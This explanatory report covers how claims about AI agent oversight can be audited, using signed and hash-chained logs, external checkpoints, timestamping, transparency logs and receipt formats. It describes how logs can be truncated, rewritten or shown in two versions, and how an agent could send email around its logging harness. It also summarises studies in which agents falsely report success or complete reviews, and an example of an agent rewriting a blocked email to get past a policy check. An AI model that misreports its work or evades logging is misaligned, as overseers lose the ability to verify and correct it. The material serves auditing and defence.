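# Evidence for claims about how AI agents are governed: signed logs, provider records, independent observation and threat models

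## What must be settled before a claim about an agent can be checked?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send email, run commands on a computer or make payments, and it keeps choosing further steps until it finishes its task. Companies that deploy agents describe how they control them. For example, they may say that a person approves every email the agent sends, that the system logs every action, or that the agent stays within its permissions. These claims appear in product documentation, answers to buyers' questionnaires and incident reports, and other people rely on them.

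Most of what anyone can learn about an agent's conduct comes from records, which are often kept by the company that made the claim. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for one group of uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could keep extensive logs that don't show whether a person approved a given email.

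### One tool call, from the model to the outside world

Suppose a lawyer asks her firm's agent to summarise a folder of documents and email the summary to outside counsel. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a run into six steps. The paper is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet.

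1. The lawyer's request reaches the harness, the software that runs the agent.
2. The harness gathers the request, its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps, and sends all of this to the model.
3. The model returns text. Here the text asks for an email tool and supplies a recipient, a message and an attachment. These values are the arguments of the call.
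4. The harness reads the text and calls the mail service.
5. The mail service returns a result, which the harness may send back to the model for another round.
6. When the run ends, the harness may report back to the lawyer.

The model only produces a request, for example to send an email, and other software carries it out or refuses it. Kasselman and colleagues would keep passwords and keys away from the model, so that nobody can trick it into disclosing them by hiding instructions in a document.

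The law firm in this example is the operator, which deploys the agent and runs the harness. The company that serves the model is the model provider, though one company may be both. The delivered email is the effect, meaning the change an action makes outside the agent's system.

Any of these parties can keep a record, meaning a stored account of what happened. The harness usually writes a log, entry by entry, while the agent runs. The model provider may store the text it received and the text it returned. The firm's mail gateway, the server that sends its outgoing mail, can log each delivery. The writer of a record is the party or component that produced it and could have changed it while writing. A record is independent if the party whose conduct is in question does not control its writer.

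A record of an action may not match the action's effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. That statement appears in the transcript, which records the run's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, but whether the customer has a seat depends on the reservations database.

Arguments about such records often involve hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a file or log entry. If anyone changes the file, its hash changes too, so matching hashes show that two copies are the same. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data.

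Hashes and signatures both support integrity, which means that entries have not changed since they were written. Completeness is a separate property, which means that every relevant event has an entry. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) tabulates what each mechanism supports. According to the table, a hash shows that the stored record matches an earlier fingerprint, but not whether the record was true or whether others are missing. A signature connects the record to a key but doesn't show whether the signer was honest.

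### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when someone has specified four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records it requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

All four must be settled before anyone reads the records. Otherwise an operator could read its logs first and then choose a month or policy version for which they show compliance. The idea comes from professional assurance, where a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and that evidence can be obtained before accepting the work.

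The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it names no policy that the agent could breach. After any incident, the operator can reply that it meant a different kind of safety, and no amount of logs would settle the matter. Even a checkable claim can go unresolved if someone loses a record that the auditor needs.

Brömme starts instead with a piece of evidence and asks what it can support. Each evidence claim states an event, the property asserted of it, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions, a limitation and the threat it addresses. For a signed approval, the limitation is that the record does not establish that the approver had the authority to approve. An auditor can use the two schemes together, Zhao's to work out which records to request and Brömme's to judge how far to rely on each one.

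*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) relies on Zhao's work to study how institutions record individual decisions. It ran automatic checks on synthetic records and found that a false record passes all of them if its fields are in order.

Zhao's definition extends an earlier framework from an overlapping group of researchers. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five dimensions that an auditor needs for a verdict on a single action:

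- Action recoverability: can the auditor reconstruct what the agent did, including the arguments?
- Lifecycle coverage: does the record include the surrounding phases, such as retries, blocked attempts and approvals?
- Policy checkability: does the record contain enough to decide whether the action complied?
- Responsibility attribution: can the auditor trace the action back through the chain of user, agent, tool and service?
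- Evidence integrity: how strong is the protection against silent changes, on a scale from none to signed?

In their example for the second dimension, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log records only the final sending, the email looks ordinary, and the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working around the policy.

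On the third dimension, Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log holds. Delay is a weak reason to leave fields out, since a tool that intercepts each call, checks it against policy and signs a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. Nian and colleagues built that tool themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, so the figure is evidence about the delay and little else.

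### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

Operators rarely make claims about a single action. They usually claim that every action of some kind follows a policy, and Zhao defines three verdicts for such claims. The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that an action within its scope took place, that the agent took it, and that it broke the policy. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms to the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

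The first two verdicts require very different evidence. Suppose a log shows that an agent sent 400 emails in a month, and the claim is that a person approved every email it sent. If an auditor can show that one email lacked approval, the claim is contradicted, whatever happened to the other 399. If the auditor matches 399 emails to approvals but can't establish whether the last one was approved, the claim is undecidable. Even matching all 400 isn't enough to support the claim unless something also shows that the agent sent no other emails, because the log would look the same if it had sent one that wasn't recorded.

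When a violation consists of something missing, such as an approval for an email, an auditor can use its absence from the log to contradict a claim only if the log is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the approval may have existed and its entry may have disappeared.

This rule is fair to operators and perhaps a little generous. Auditors will seldom contradict the claims of an operator that keeps poor records, because they will keep running into gaps. Zhao deals with part of the problem by having auditors report a lost log as a finding in its own right, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. A buyer can settle that question in the contract by treating "undecidable" as a failure to deliver.

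### Rewriting "a person approves every external email"

This sentence sounds much more precise than "our agent is safe", but it still can't be audited because it specifies no time period or policy. A reader can't tell whether one approval may cover ten emails, whether a click in a chat window counts, or where to find out.

In Zhao's version for an imaginary firm, the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 complied with policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant that lists its recipient and the hash of its attachment. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient.

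A grant is a permission issued by an authorization server, a service separate from the agent. Usually, the person signs in to that server, sees what the agent is requesting and approves it, and the server then issues the agent a token to present when it acts. P-7 requires this because a confirmation box in the agent's own interface leaves only a record written by the agent's side. Kasselman and colleagues also hold that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that the agent must tie them to a grant from the server.

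Three records are relevant to the rewritten claim. The agent's log comes from the agent's side, the grant log from the authorization server, and the delivery log from the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The gateway also computes the hash of each attachment itself. If the delivery log is complete for March, it provides the evidence of coverage.

The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts approval in batches. An operator that passed the audit and kept advertising that "a person approves every external email" would therefore be claiming more than anyone had checked.

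### The March emails

Zhao then considers the claim under five states of the evidence. Zhao constructed the case for teaching and wrote the records without running an agent.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Configuration only | A tool list that lets the agent email any domain, and settings that include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings contain no record of what the agent sent |
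| B. Three records agree (email tx-19) | Agent's log, grant log and gateway log with the same recipient and attachment hash | This email complied | Three separate writers recorded matching facts, and the approval came first |
| C. Confirmation without a grant (email tx-23) | A confirmation in the chat interface, a delivery in the gateway log, and a complete grant log with no matching grant | This email violated P-7; March claim contradicted | A confirmation is not a grant |
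| D. Lost server log (email tx-31) | An agent's log entry that names no grant; no server log for that hour | This email undecidable | The grant may have existed in the log that the firm lost |
| E. Signed log with three emails, gateway with four | An agent's log whose signatures verify, and a gateway log with one extra email | The fourth email undecidable | The account that sent it may have had other users |

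State A rules out a common kind of evidence, a screenshot of a settings page with the approval step switched on. The screenshot shows how someone configured the agent but contains no information about March. It does show that the agent could email any domain, although its task involved only one outside lawyer.

In State B, the authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, to the same recipient and with the same attachment hash. This is the strongest evidence available in this case, but it covers only one email. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match each of the other March deliveries to an approval in the same way.

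In State C, which decides the case, the agent sent an attachment to a press address after someone clicked to confirm in the chat interface, but no grant covers it. The finding of "contradicted" depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which a covering grant could have been created. Because P-7 accepts approval in advance, that period reaches back as far as a grant could remain valid, and a gap anywhere in it would change the finding to "undecidable". The finding does not settle whether the user meant to send the document, since the records establish only that the interface logged a confirmation under that user's account.

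In State D, the auditor also can't find a grant, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour, and the agent's log lacks the identifier that would have connected the email to other records. Reporting a violation would mistake missing records for proof that one occurred.

In State E, the agent's log verifies but contains only three of the four emails with attachments that the gateway delivered from the agent's account. This is the most important problem for anyone who sells or buys signed logs. The log is signed and hash-chained, meaning that each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before so that later edits show. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, or the log may have dropped an entry. Someone may have rewritten the whole chain, which an auditor could rule out only with a checkpoint held by another party (a stored note of how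 many entries the log held, and its latest fingerprint, at a given moment). Or a person using the same account may have sent the email. The server holds no grant for it, so whether the agent acted without a grant depends on who sent it. The gateway did not record which program had connected.

The firm can close each gap with ordinary measures. It can put an identifier on every email it sends, have the gateway record the sending program, and store checkpoints with an outsider. Better still, the gateway could check for a grant before it delivers anything.

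Whether a record is independent depends on who is under suspicion. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as the party under audit, and assumes that the gateway and the authorization server, which other teams run, record accurately. That is reasonable if the suspicion falls on a careless agent team. But if a customer suspects the whole firm, the case contains no independent record, because all three record-keepers answer to the same management. The case also contains no measurements. Zhao has not tested how often auditors who follow the method reach the right verdict, but suggests a trial that would plant known violations in complete records and then delete parts of them.

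### Six claims that operators commonly make

The same treatment works for other familiar statements. Zhao lists six, with the least evidence that would settle each one.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run's records for the model, the tool definitions and each control, all matching the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model also covers the controls around it |
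| "Every external action is logged." | A match in both directions between the log, with each action's arguments, and an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each transmission, a grant that a user approved, valid at the time and covering the arguments | What the approver understood; who bears legal responsibility |
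| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the records for the two claims above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and a hash chain that verify against keys and a checkpoint in another party's hands, plus a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Proof against all tampering; events that no second record covers |
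| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The exact object and tool version evaluated, a comparison with a trivial method on each data source, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

The second, third and fifth claims all need a record that the agent's side does not control, and the fourth needs one as a result. Recording an action's arguments matters nearly as much. An auditor who has to know whether the person approved this recipient and this file learns little from a permission to "send email". Zhao reads the successor to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as requiring seven minimum fields in an audit record and leaving the arguments out. That can still change, since an Internet-Draft is work in progress and creates no legal duty. The status page of the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* shows only that a working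 group adopted the earlier text and replaced it with the new one.

The sixth claim concerns a test result and raises a different problem, because a vendor can quote a correct overall score that, on its own, doesn't show whether its detector works. Zhao illustrates this with CatchBench, a benchmark from the same research group. One part of it scores methods for spotting agents whose configuration gives them more privileges than their task needs, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. A set of rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 overall, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six they did slightly worse than flagging everything. On one source, a rule that used only the order in which the configuration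 declared things scored a perfect 1.000, which reflects how somebody assembled the data rather than anything about privileges.

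## What does a valid signature on a log prove?

Tamper-evident logging is a set of techniques for storing records so that later changes show. Engineers build it up in layers. They hash an entry, sign it, link it to the entry before, store a checkpoint with another party, have an outside service timestamp it, and sometimes register it in a shared log. The phrase "the signature verifies" hides these layers, because people can take it as an answer to any of five questions:

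- Which key signed the entry?
- Who controls that key?
- Has the content changed since the signing?
- When did the signing take place?
- Did everyone who looked at the log see the same log?

A valid signature answers the first question and, for the entry it covers, the third. The other three need help from outside the log.

Suppose the law firm's agent does four things one morning, and the harness writes an entry for each:

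| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| e1 | 10:01, read the case folder |
| e2 | 10:02, emailed a summary to outside counsel |
| e3 | 10:05, read the contacts list |
| e4 | 10:06, emailed the summary to a press address |

### Hashing and signing a single entry

H stands for a hash function such as SHA-256. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) require that the function be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find two different inputs that give the same result. If an auditor noted H(e2) at noon, she can tell in the evening whether anyone has changed entry 2. The firm can give her the hash without showing her the email, and Haber and Stornetta had their users submit hashes instead of documents for the same reason. But she has to keep the hash where nobody who can edit the entry can reach it. If it is in the same file as the entry, anyone who edits the entry can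 replace the old hash with a new one.

A signature lets a verifier detect changes to a log entry made by anyone who lacks the signing key. The harness signs entry e2 with its secret key k, producing s2 = Sign(k, e2). If s2 is valid, the verifier learns which key signed the entry and that its content has not changed since it was signed.

A valid signature doesn't prove who controls the key. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a format in which every record carries its own public key, so someone could invent a whole log, sign it with a new key, and pass every hash and signature check. Sahu requires the verifier to compare the key with one obtained separately, and warns that anyone who skips this step verifies only "that an adversary is internally consistent". Even a matching key may have been copied, so the threat model needs to cover who has access to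 it.

An entry signed with the right key can still be false. The receipt format in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) includes an optional field that the agent fills in to group its own steps. Farley notes that the signature covers this field but doesn't guarantee its accuracy, and that a malicious agent could enter misleading values. Likewise, a harness's signature doesn't guarantee the accuracy of anything the harness writes before signing.

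Separate signatures also leave the set of entries unprotected. If someone removes e2 together with s2, the other three signatures still verify.

### Chaining the four entries

A hash chain ties the entries together by including each hash in the next one:

```
h1 = H(e1)
h2 = H(h1, e2)
h3 = H(h2, e3)
h4 = H(h3, e4)
```

The harness now signs these values instead of the bare entries, so that s1 = Sign(k, h1), and so on up to s4. Since h4 depends on h3, h3 on h2 and h2 on h1, the last signature covers all four of the morning's entries.

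Suppose an outsider without the key changes the recipient in entry 2. The verifier computes H(h1, e2) from the altered text, gets a value different from the stored h2, and reports a failure at entry 2. The outsider could also recompute and replace h2, h3 and h4, which would make the chain consistent again. But s2, s3 and s4 are signatures of the old values, so they would no longer verify. Without signatures, the verifier would not detect this change unless it had the original h4 from another source.

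Suppose someone deletes entry 4, the email to the press, along with h4 and s4. The remaining hashes are correct and the remaining signatures are valid, so the verifier sees a valid log with three entries. The attacker needs no key or special skill. Deleting entry 2 would have been detectable because h3 depends on h2, but no later hash depends on h4.

Some current proposals are careless about this limit. Sahu claims in the abstract that a verifier with only the records and the public key can detect the deletion of any earlier record, but explains in the security section that anyone can cut records off the end without leaving a trace. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) requires, as a condition of membership, that the removal of any record be detectable "from the records alone", and states no exception for the last one. The four-entry log shows that a chain can't meet that condition by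 itself. Before relying on a claim that any deletion can be detected, a buyer should check whether it excludes records cut from the end.

The firm, or anyone else who can use k, can also write a new entry 2, recompute h2, h3 and h4, and sign all three again. The verifier then finds an unbroken chain and four valid signatures. A laptop can compute the three hashes and three signatures in well under a second. If the operator under suspicion holds the key, the signatures give the auditor no protection against this kind of rewriting.

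### Protecting yesterday's entries from today's intruder

An intruder who takes over the logging machine also gets its key, and researchers worked on that case first. In the late 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, the property that an intruder should not be able to forge entries from before the break-in. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to achieve this with little computation. The method also encrypts the entries so that the intruder can't read the old ones.

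The machine replaces its key after every entry. It starts with a secret A1, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j it computes a seal and then a new key:

```
Zj   = MAC(Aj, hj)
Aj+1 = H(Aj)
```

A MAC (message authentication code) works like a signature, except that the checker needs the same secret key. The logging machine then erases Aj. An intruder who arrives after the fourth entry finds only A5. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, he can't recover A2, which he would need to seal a false entry 2. He can still delete old entries, but he can't forge convincing replacements.

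Schneier and Kelsey set out the limits in the earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Once an attacker has taken over the machine, it writes whatever the attacker wants in the log. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Prevention would take hardware that nobody can overwrite, or a paper printout. The deletion can be detected only if the compromised machine later contacts the trusted one.

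The scheme also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. It is reasonable to assume this of an honest operator who suffers a break-in, but a dishonest operator could alter the harness to keep a copy of A1 and compute every later key from it. Forward integrity therefore gives little protection to a customer who distrusts the operator.

### Giving a checkpoint to someone else

A checkpoint held by another party lets a verifier detect both the missing last entry and the rewritten chain. At 10:07 the harness sends the pair (4, h4) to an outsider, such as the firm's auditor or a customer. Later, the verifier gets the pair directly from that outsider and compares it with the log.

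| What happened to the log | Hashes and signatures | Comparison with (4, h4) |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider edited entry 2 | Fail at entry 2 | Recomputed final hash differs |
| Someone removed entry 4 | All valid | Log has three entries instead of four |
| The key holder rewrote entry 2 and signed again after 10:07 | All valid | Final hash differs |
| The key holder rewrote entry 2 and signed again before 10:07 | All valid | Matches |

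The third row shows the main benefit. To pass the comparison with an altered log, the operator would have to find a different history that also ends in h4, and H was chosen to make that infeasible. The last row shows the limit. The outsider only knows the state of the log when the checkpoint arrived, so the operator can rewrite entries before then without being detected. It can also rewrite entries after the fourth until the next checkpoint arrives. Sending a checkpoint every minute leaves much less time for this than sending one every quarter.

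A checkpoint also doesn't say which entry changed, and it can't restore the original. For that, someone needs an earlier copy of the log.

Sahu says a checkpoint should contain at least the chain's identity, the number of records and the latest hash, all signed, and suggests that an independent party countersign it. The proposed format doesn't require checkpoints, however, because some intended users run machines that are cut off from any network. The choice makes sense for those users, but a log that fully follows the format can lose its last day of records without any sign that they are missing.

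In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, logging machines can do without a dedicated witness by exchanging their latest hashes and each recording the other's in its own log. If two firms' agents did this, neither firm could rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log, unless the two firms colluded.

### What a timestamp adds

The harness took the time on each entry in the example from its own clock, so the firm could have written all four entries in the afternoon and put morning times on them. Sahu tells verifiers not to rely on such times when an adversary controls the machine.

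A timestamping service can limit this. It receives h4, attaches the current time, say 18:00, and signs both. Since h4 depends on all four entries, they must have existed by 18:00. The firm could still have made them up at 17:59. Haber and Stornetta say that if any time passes between writing and stamping a document, the timestamp is evidence only that nobody back-dated the document.

To show that an entry was written no earlier than a certain time, the firm has to include something in it that nobody could have predicted before then (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992). If entry 1 quoted a share price from that morning's market opening, the firm could not have written it the day before. Together with the 18:00 timestamp, this would show that the log was written between the market opening and 18:00. The agent's actions could still have happened at some other time, since these limits apply only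 to when the entries were written.

All of this assumes the service is honest. Haber and Stornetta saw that a signature doesn't stop the service from putting a false time on a document, and they proposed two ways to constrain the service.

In the first, the service links its customers' requests. The certificate for request number n is a signed tuple:

```
Cn = (n, tn, IDn, yn, Ln)
Ln = (tn-1, IDn-1, yn-1, H(Ln-1))
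```

Here tn is the time, IDn identifies the customer, yn is the hash of the document, and Ln carries details of the previous request. The service also tells each customer who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs and check that it contains yn. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other customers already hold. To post-date one, it would need details of requests it hasn't yet received. The remaining fraud is to fabricate a chain of certificates too long for even the most suspicious challenger to check in full.

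*Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later presented a collusion attack on the linked scheme. The attack works if the checker uses only the stated time, although the scheme was also meant to establish the order of requests. Whoever checks the certificates therefore has to follow the links.

Publishing a hash widely makes it much harder to pass off a fabricated run as real. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash in the *New York Times*. Surety would have to alter old newspapers in libraries to change its history.

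The second proposal needs no central service. The document's hash selects k other users at random, and each of them signs it with the time. A cheater needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction p of users is dishonest, finding one takes (1/p)^k attempts on average, or about a trillion when half the users are dishonest and k is 40.

### Why a proof of inclusion does not rule out two histories

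Checking one entry against h4 means going through the chain, which is slow when a log has millions of entries. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta therefore brought trees into timestamping. For the example log, the tree has three more hashes above those of the entries:

```
a = H(H(e1), H(e2))
b = H(H(e3), H(e4))
r = H(a, b)
```

The keeper of the log can prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree with root r by supplying only H(e4) and a. The verifier computes b, then the root, and checks that it matches r. This is called an inclusion proof, and for a million entries it takes 20 hashes.

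In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed a tree for logs that doesn't require anyone to trust the log's keeper. It adds a second short proof, called a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier version unchanged.

A transparency log uses such a structure to let many parties check the same sequence of signed statements. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises it under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own registration policy, adds the statement to its log, and returns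 a signed proof of inclusion.

That proof shows that the statement is in a log with a particular root, but not that the service keeps only one log. Suppose it keeps two. In the first, entry 2 records an email with an approval, and the root is r. In the second, entry 2 records the same email without the approval, and the root is r*. The service shows the first log to a regulator and the second to a customer. Both ask for proof that entry 3 is included, and both receive a valid proof because entry 3 is in both logs, so neither can discover the difference alone.

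Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation. To detect it, the regulator and the customer have to compare the roots they received, and someone has to be responsible for doing this regularly. Two different roots for a log of four entries, both signed by the service, are evidence of misconduct that the service can't easily explain away. If one root covers four entries and the other seven, they need a consistency proof to establish whether the longer log extends the shorter.

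The architecture requires the service's data structure to prevent equivocation, and lets anyone with access to the log replay all of it to check. The service must return inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. Someone who holds one proof and has no access to the log therefore relies on others to monitor the service. Toraman (2026) adapts the architecture to agents in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, and acknowledges that registration alone doesn't protect someone who checks a record offline against equivocation, and that the profile doesn't specify the monitoring that would.

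Birkholz and colleagues write that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, which may be false, and that issuers can register some statements while holding back others. The log need not list statements in the order issuers signed them unless the service's policy requires it. The law firm's policy P-7 requires approval before sending, but an approval that appears above an email in the log would not prove that the approval came first.

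### The competing receipt formats for agents

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their document for software supply chains, and it is a Proposed Standard with IETF consensus. No comparable standard exists for records of what agents do, but there are many proposals for receipts, meaning signed records of single agent actions. (SCITT uses "receipt" differently, for the service's proof of inclusion.) Sahu lists seven competing formats but is not a neutral source, having proposed an eighth.

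The proposals by Sahu, Toraman, Farley and Msebenzi are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit. An individual draft has no official standing at the IETF and expires within six months unless its author renews it. Its front page carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". A vendor that advertises conformity with one of these drafts is conforming to a proposal that may change or disappear. Toraman's August 2026 revision, for example, rejects some receipts that the previous version allowed.

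| Proposal | What a receipt records | How receipts are linked | Notable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu | An attempted action, its details and whether it succeeded | Hash of the exact bytes of the previous record | Anyone can verify without a network or an outside service |
| Toraman | An action, the type of party behind it and the verdict on it | Hash chain, with checkpoints | An issuer can register receipts with a SCITT service |
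| Farley | A decision to allow, deny or limit a tool call | Optional hash of the previous receipt | The issuer can disclose one field and keep the others hidden |
| Msebenzi | A command, file operation or tool call, with its outcome | Hash chain for each session | The issuer must record blocked and failed actions too |

Msebenzi's rule about blocked and failed actions addresses the rewritten-email example from Nian and colleagues, in which a log that recorded only successes concealed an earlier refusal. Farley's decision receipt, by contrast, names the tool and the decision but leaves out the raw request, so an auditor can't tell from it alone whether the agent wrote to the approved recipient. An optional hash of the request would help, but only if someone kept the original request to compare it with.

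In Sahu's scheme, a deployment may add its own fields to a receipt. The receipt's signature doesn't cover these fields, and only the hash in the next receipt does. Added fields in the newest receipt can therefore be changed until the next action. Sahu also reports four independent programs for checking receipts, but the first and last on the list are the same command-line tool, so there are at most three.

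None of the four drafts includes a test against attackers, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports one. Its prototype chains log entries, groups them into trees and publishes each group's root on a public blockchain. On synthetic workloads, it detected every attempted edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the roots for 100,000 events in groups of 100 cost $2.30. The perfect detection is not very impressive, because mathematics guarantees most of it if the code is right. The overhead and cost figures are more useful, because they make it hard for an operator to argue that outside checkpoints are too expensive. With groups of 100, however, up to 99 recent entries can be waiting for publication at any time.

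Few operators need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral third party. If they have, a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. A firm that only wants to check its own staff can use storage that nobody can overwrite.

### The email that nobody logged

Suppose the agent sent a fifth email at 10:08 through a script that called the mail service directly. The call bypassed the harness, so the harness wrote no entry. The firm has all the protections described above, and an auditor now checks each one.

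None of the checks on this log is evidence about the fifth email, because all of them would have given the same results if that email had never existed. The four entries match their hashes, the signatures verify, and the key belongs to the firm. The log matches the auditor's own checkpoint, (4, h4), taken at 10:30, and the timestamp is genuine. The transparency service supplies an inclusion proof for every entry, and the customer and the regulator hold the same root.

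Sahu, who designed the format, writes that it can't support a claim that the log shows everything the agent did, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal for their recorder. More frequent checkpoints or a stronger signature wouldn't help, because they protect an entry only after it has been written. To find the fifth email, the auditor would need the mail gateway's delivery log, which also revealed the extra email in the March case.

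## Why does a signed entry not show that an action took effect?

A signed log entry can record an email that never arrived. Entry 2 in the law firm's log reads "emailed a summary to outside counsel". Its signature verifies and nobody has altered it, but counsel may have received nothing because the mail service rejected the address or lost the message in a queue. An email can also go out without being logged.

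Three premises explain how this is possible:

1. A valid signature binds a key to a string of text.
2. The string reports an event outside the signing program, here the sending of an email.
3. The signing procedure takes the string as its input and does not observe the event.

A signature can be valid even if the report is false. The harness computes the signature from the key and the text, so it would produce a valid one even if the email had never gone out.

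This doesn't make signed entries worthless. How much an entry tells an auditor about the effect depends on a ratio:

```
P(entry | email arrived) / P(entry | email did not arrive)
```

If the harness writes the entry only after the recipient's server confirms delivery, the entry is unlikely to exist for an email that never arrived, so it is good evidence of delivery. If the harness writes the entry when it calls the mail service, the entry will almost certainly exist whether or not the email arrived, so it is almost no evidence of delivery. The signature looks the same in both cases, so an auditor needs to know when the harness writes the entry and what response it waits for first.

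### Does it help if the signer is honest?

An honest operator can still sign a false entry, because it can be wrong about what happened in the receiving system. For example, a harness might record "emailed" when the mail service returned only "queued", which means the message was waiting to be sent.

The problem is worse when the harness copies the model's account of its own work into the log. Several 2026 studies compared such accounts with what actually happened, and their results give a rough idea of how often an honest operator would sign a false entry.

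*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims that they had completed a task with the state of the systems they were supposed to change. The first dataset came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compares the final database with the result the task required. In one kind of failure, the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it.

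Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent's closing message claimed success. These false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs, which is the better guide to how often a signed "done" would be false in this setting. Advani labelled the messages by searching for set phrases such as "successfully", and the labels matched a manual check of 200 failures 91.5% of the time.

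The second dataset is closer to what a log contains. In AppWorld, a test built around personal apps such as email and shopping, the agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had filled in this field and found that it had written "success" in 1,425 (76%). These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

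Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs in AppWorld because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. For those designs, the ratio above is exactly 1 among finished runs. Even if an operator signed and chained every one of these fields, a reader could not tell from them whether the task had succeeded.

Having another model read the record does little to solve this problem. Advani asked five models to pick out the false claims in tau2-bench, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving them the full task specification made little difference, since they tended to take confident closing language as a sign of completion. A simple statistical classifier did better, at about 0.83, but when it flagged one run in ten, half of the flagged runs were false alarms. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the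 agent's record with the state of the system.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different kind of claim. They asked agents to review every file in a collection and report how they did it, then checked each report against the agent's tool calls. The tasks included a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs. They used a generous standard, counting a file as touched if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

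Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 68%. Their reports on those 774 runs break down as follows:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| A complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| That the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Smyth and colleagues built only five scenarios and designed them to make thoroughness hard, so these rates don't apply to agents in general. A program measured which files each agent had touched, but a language model sorted the reports into the three categories.

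Operators should log the tool calls themselves and never rely on the agent's summary of them. Such a log can show that a file was read, because the harness handles the file's contents, but not that an email was delivered or a payment settled, because the last step happens on somebody else's system.

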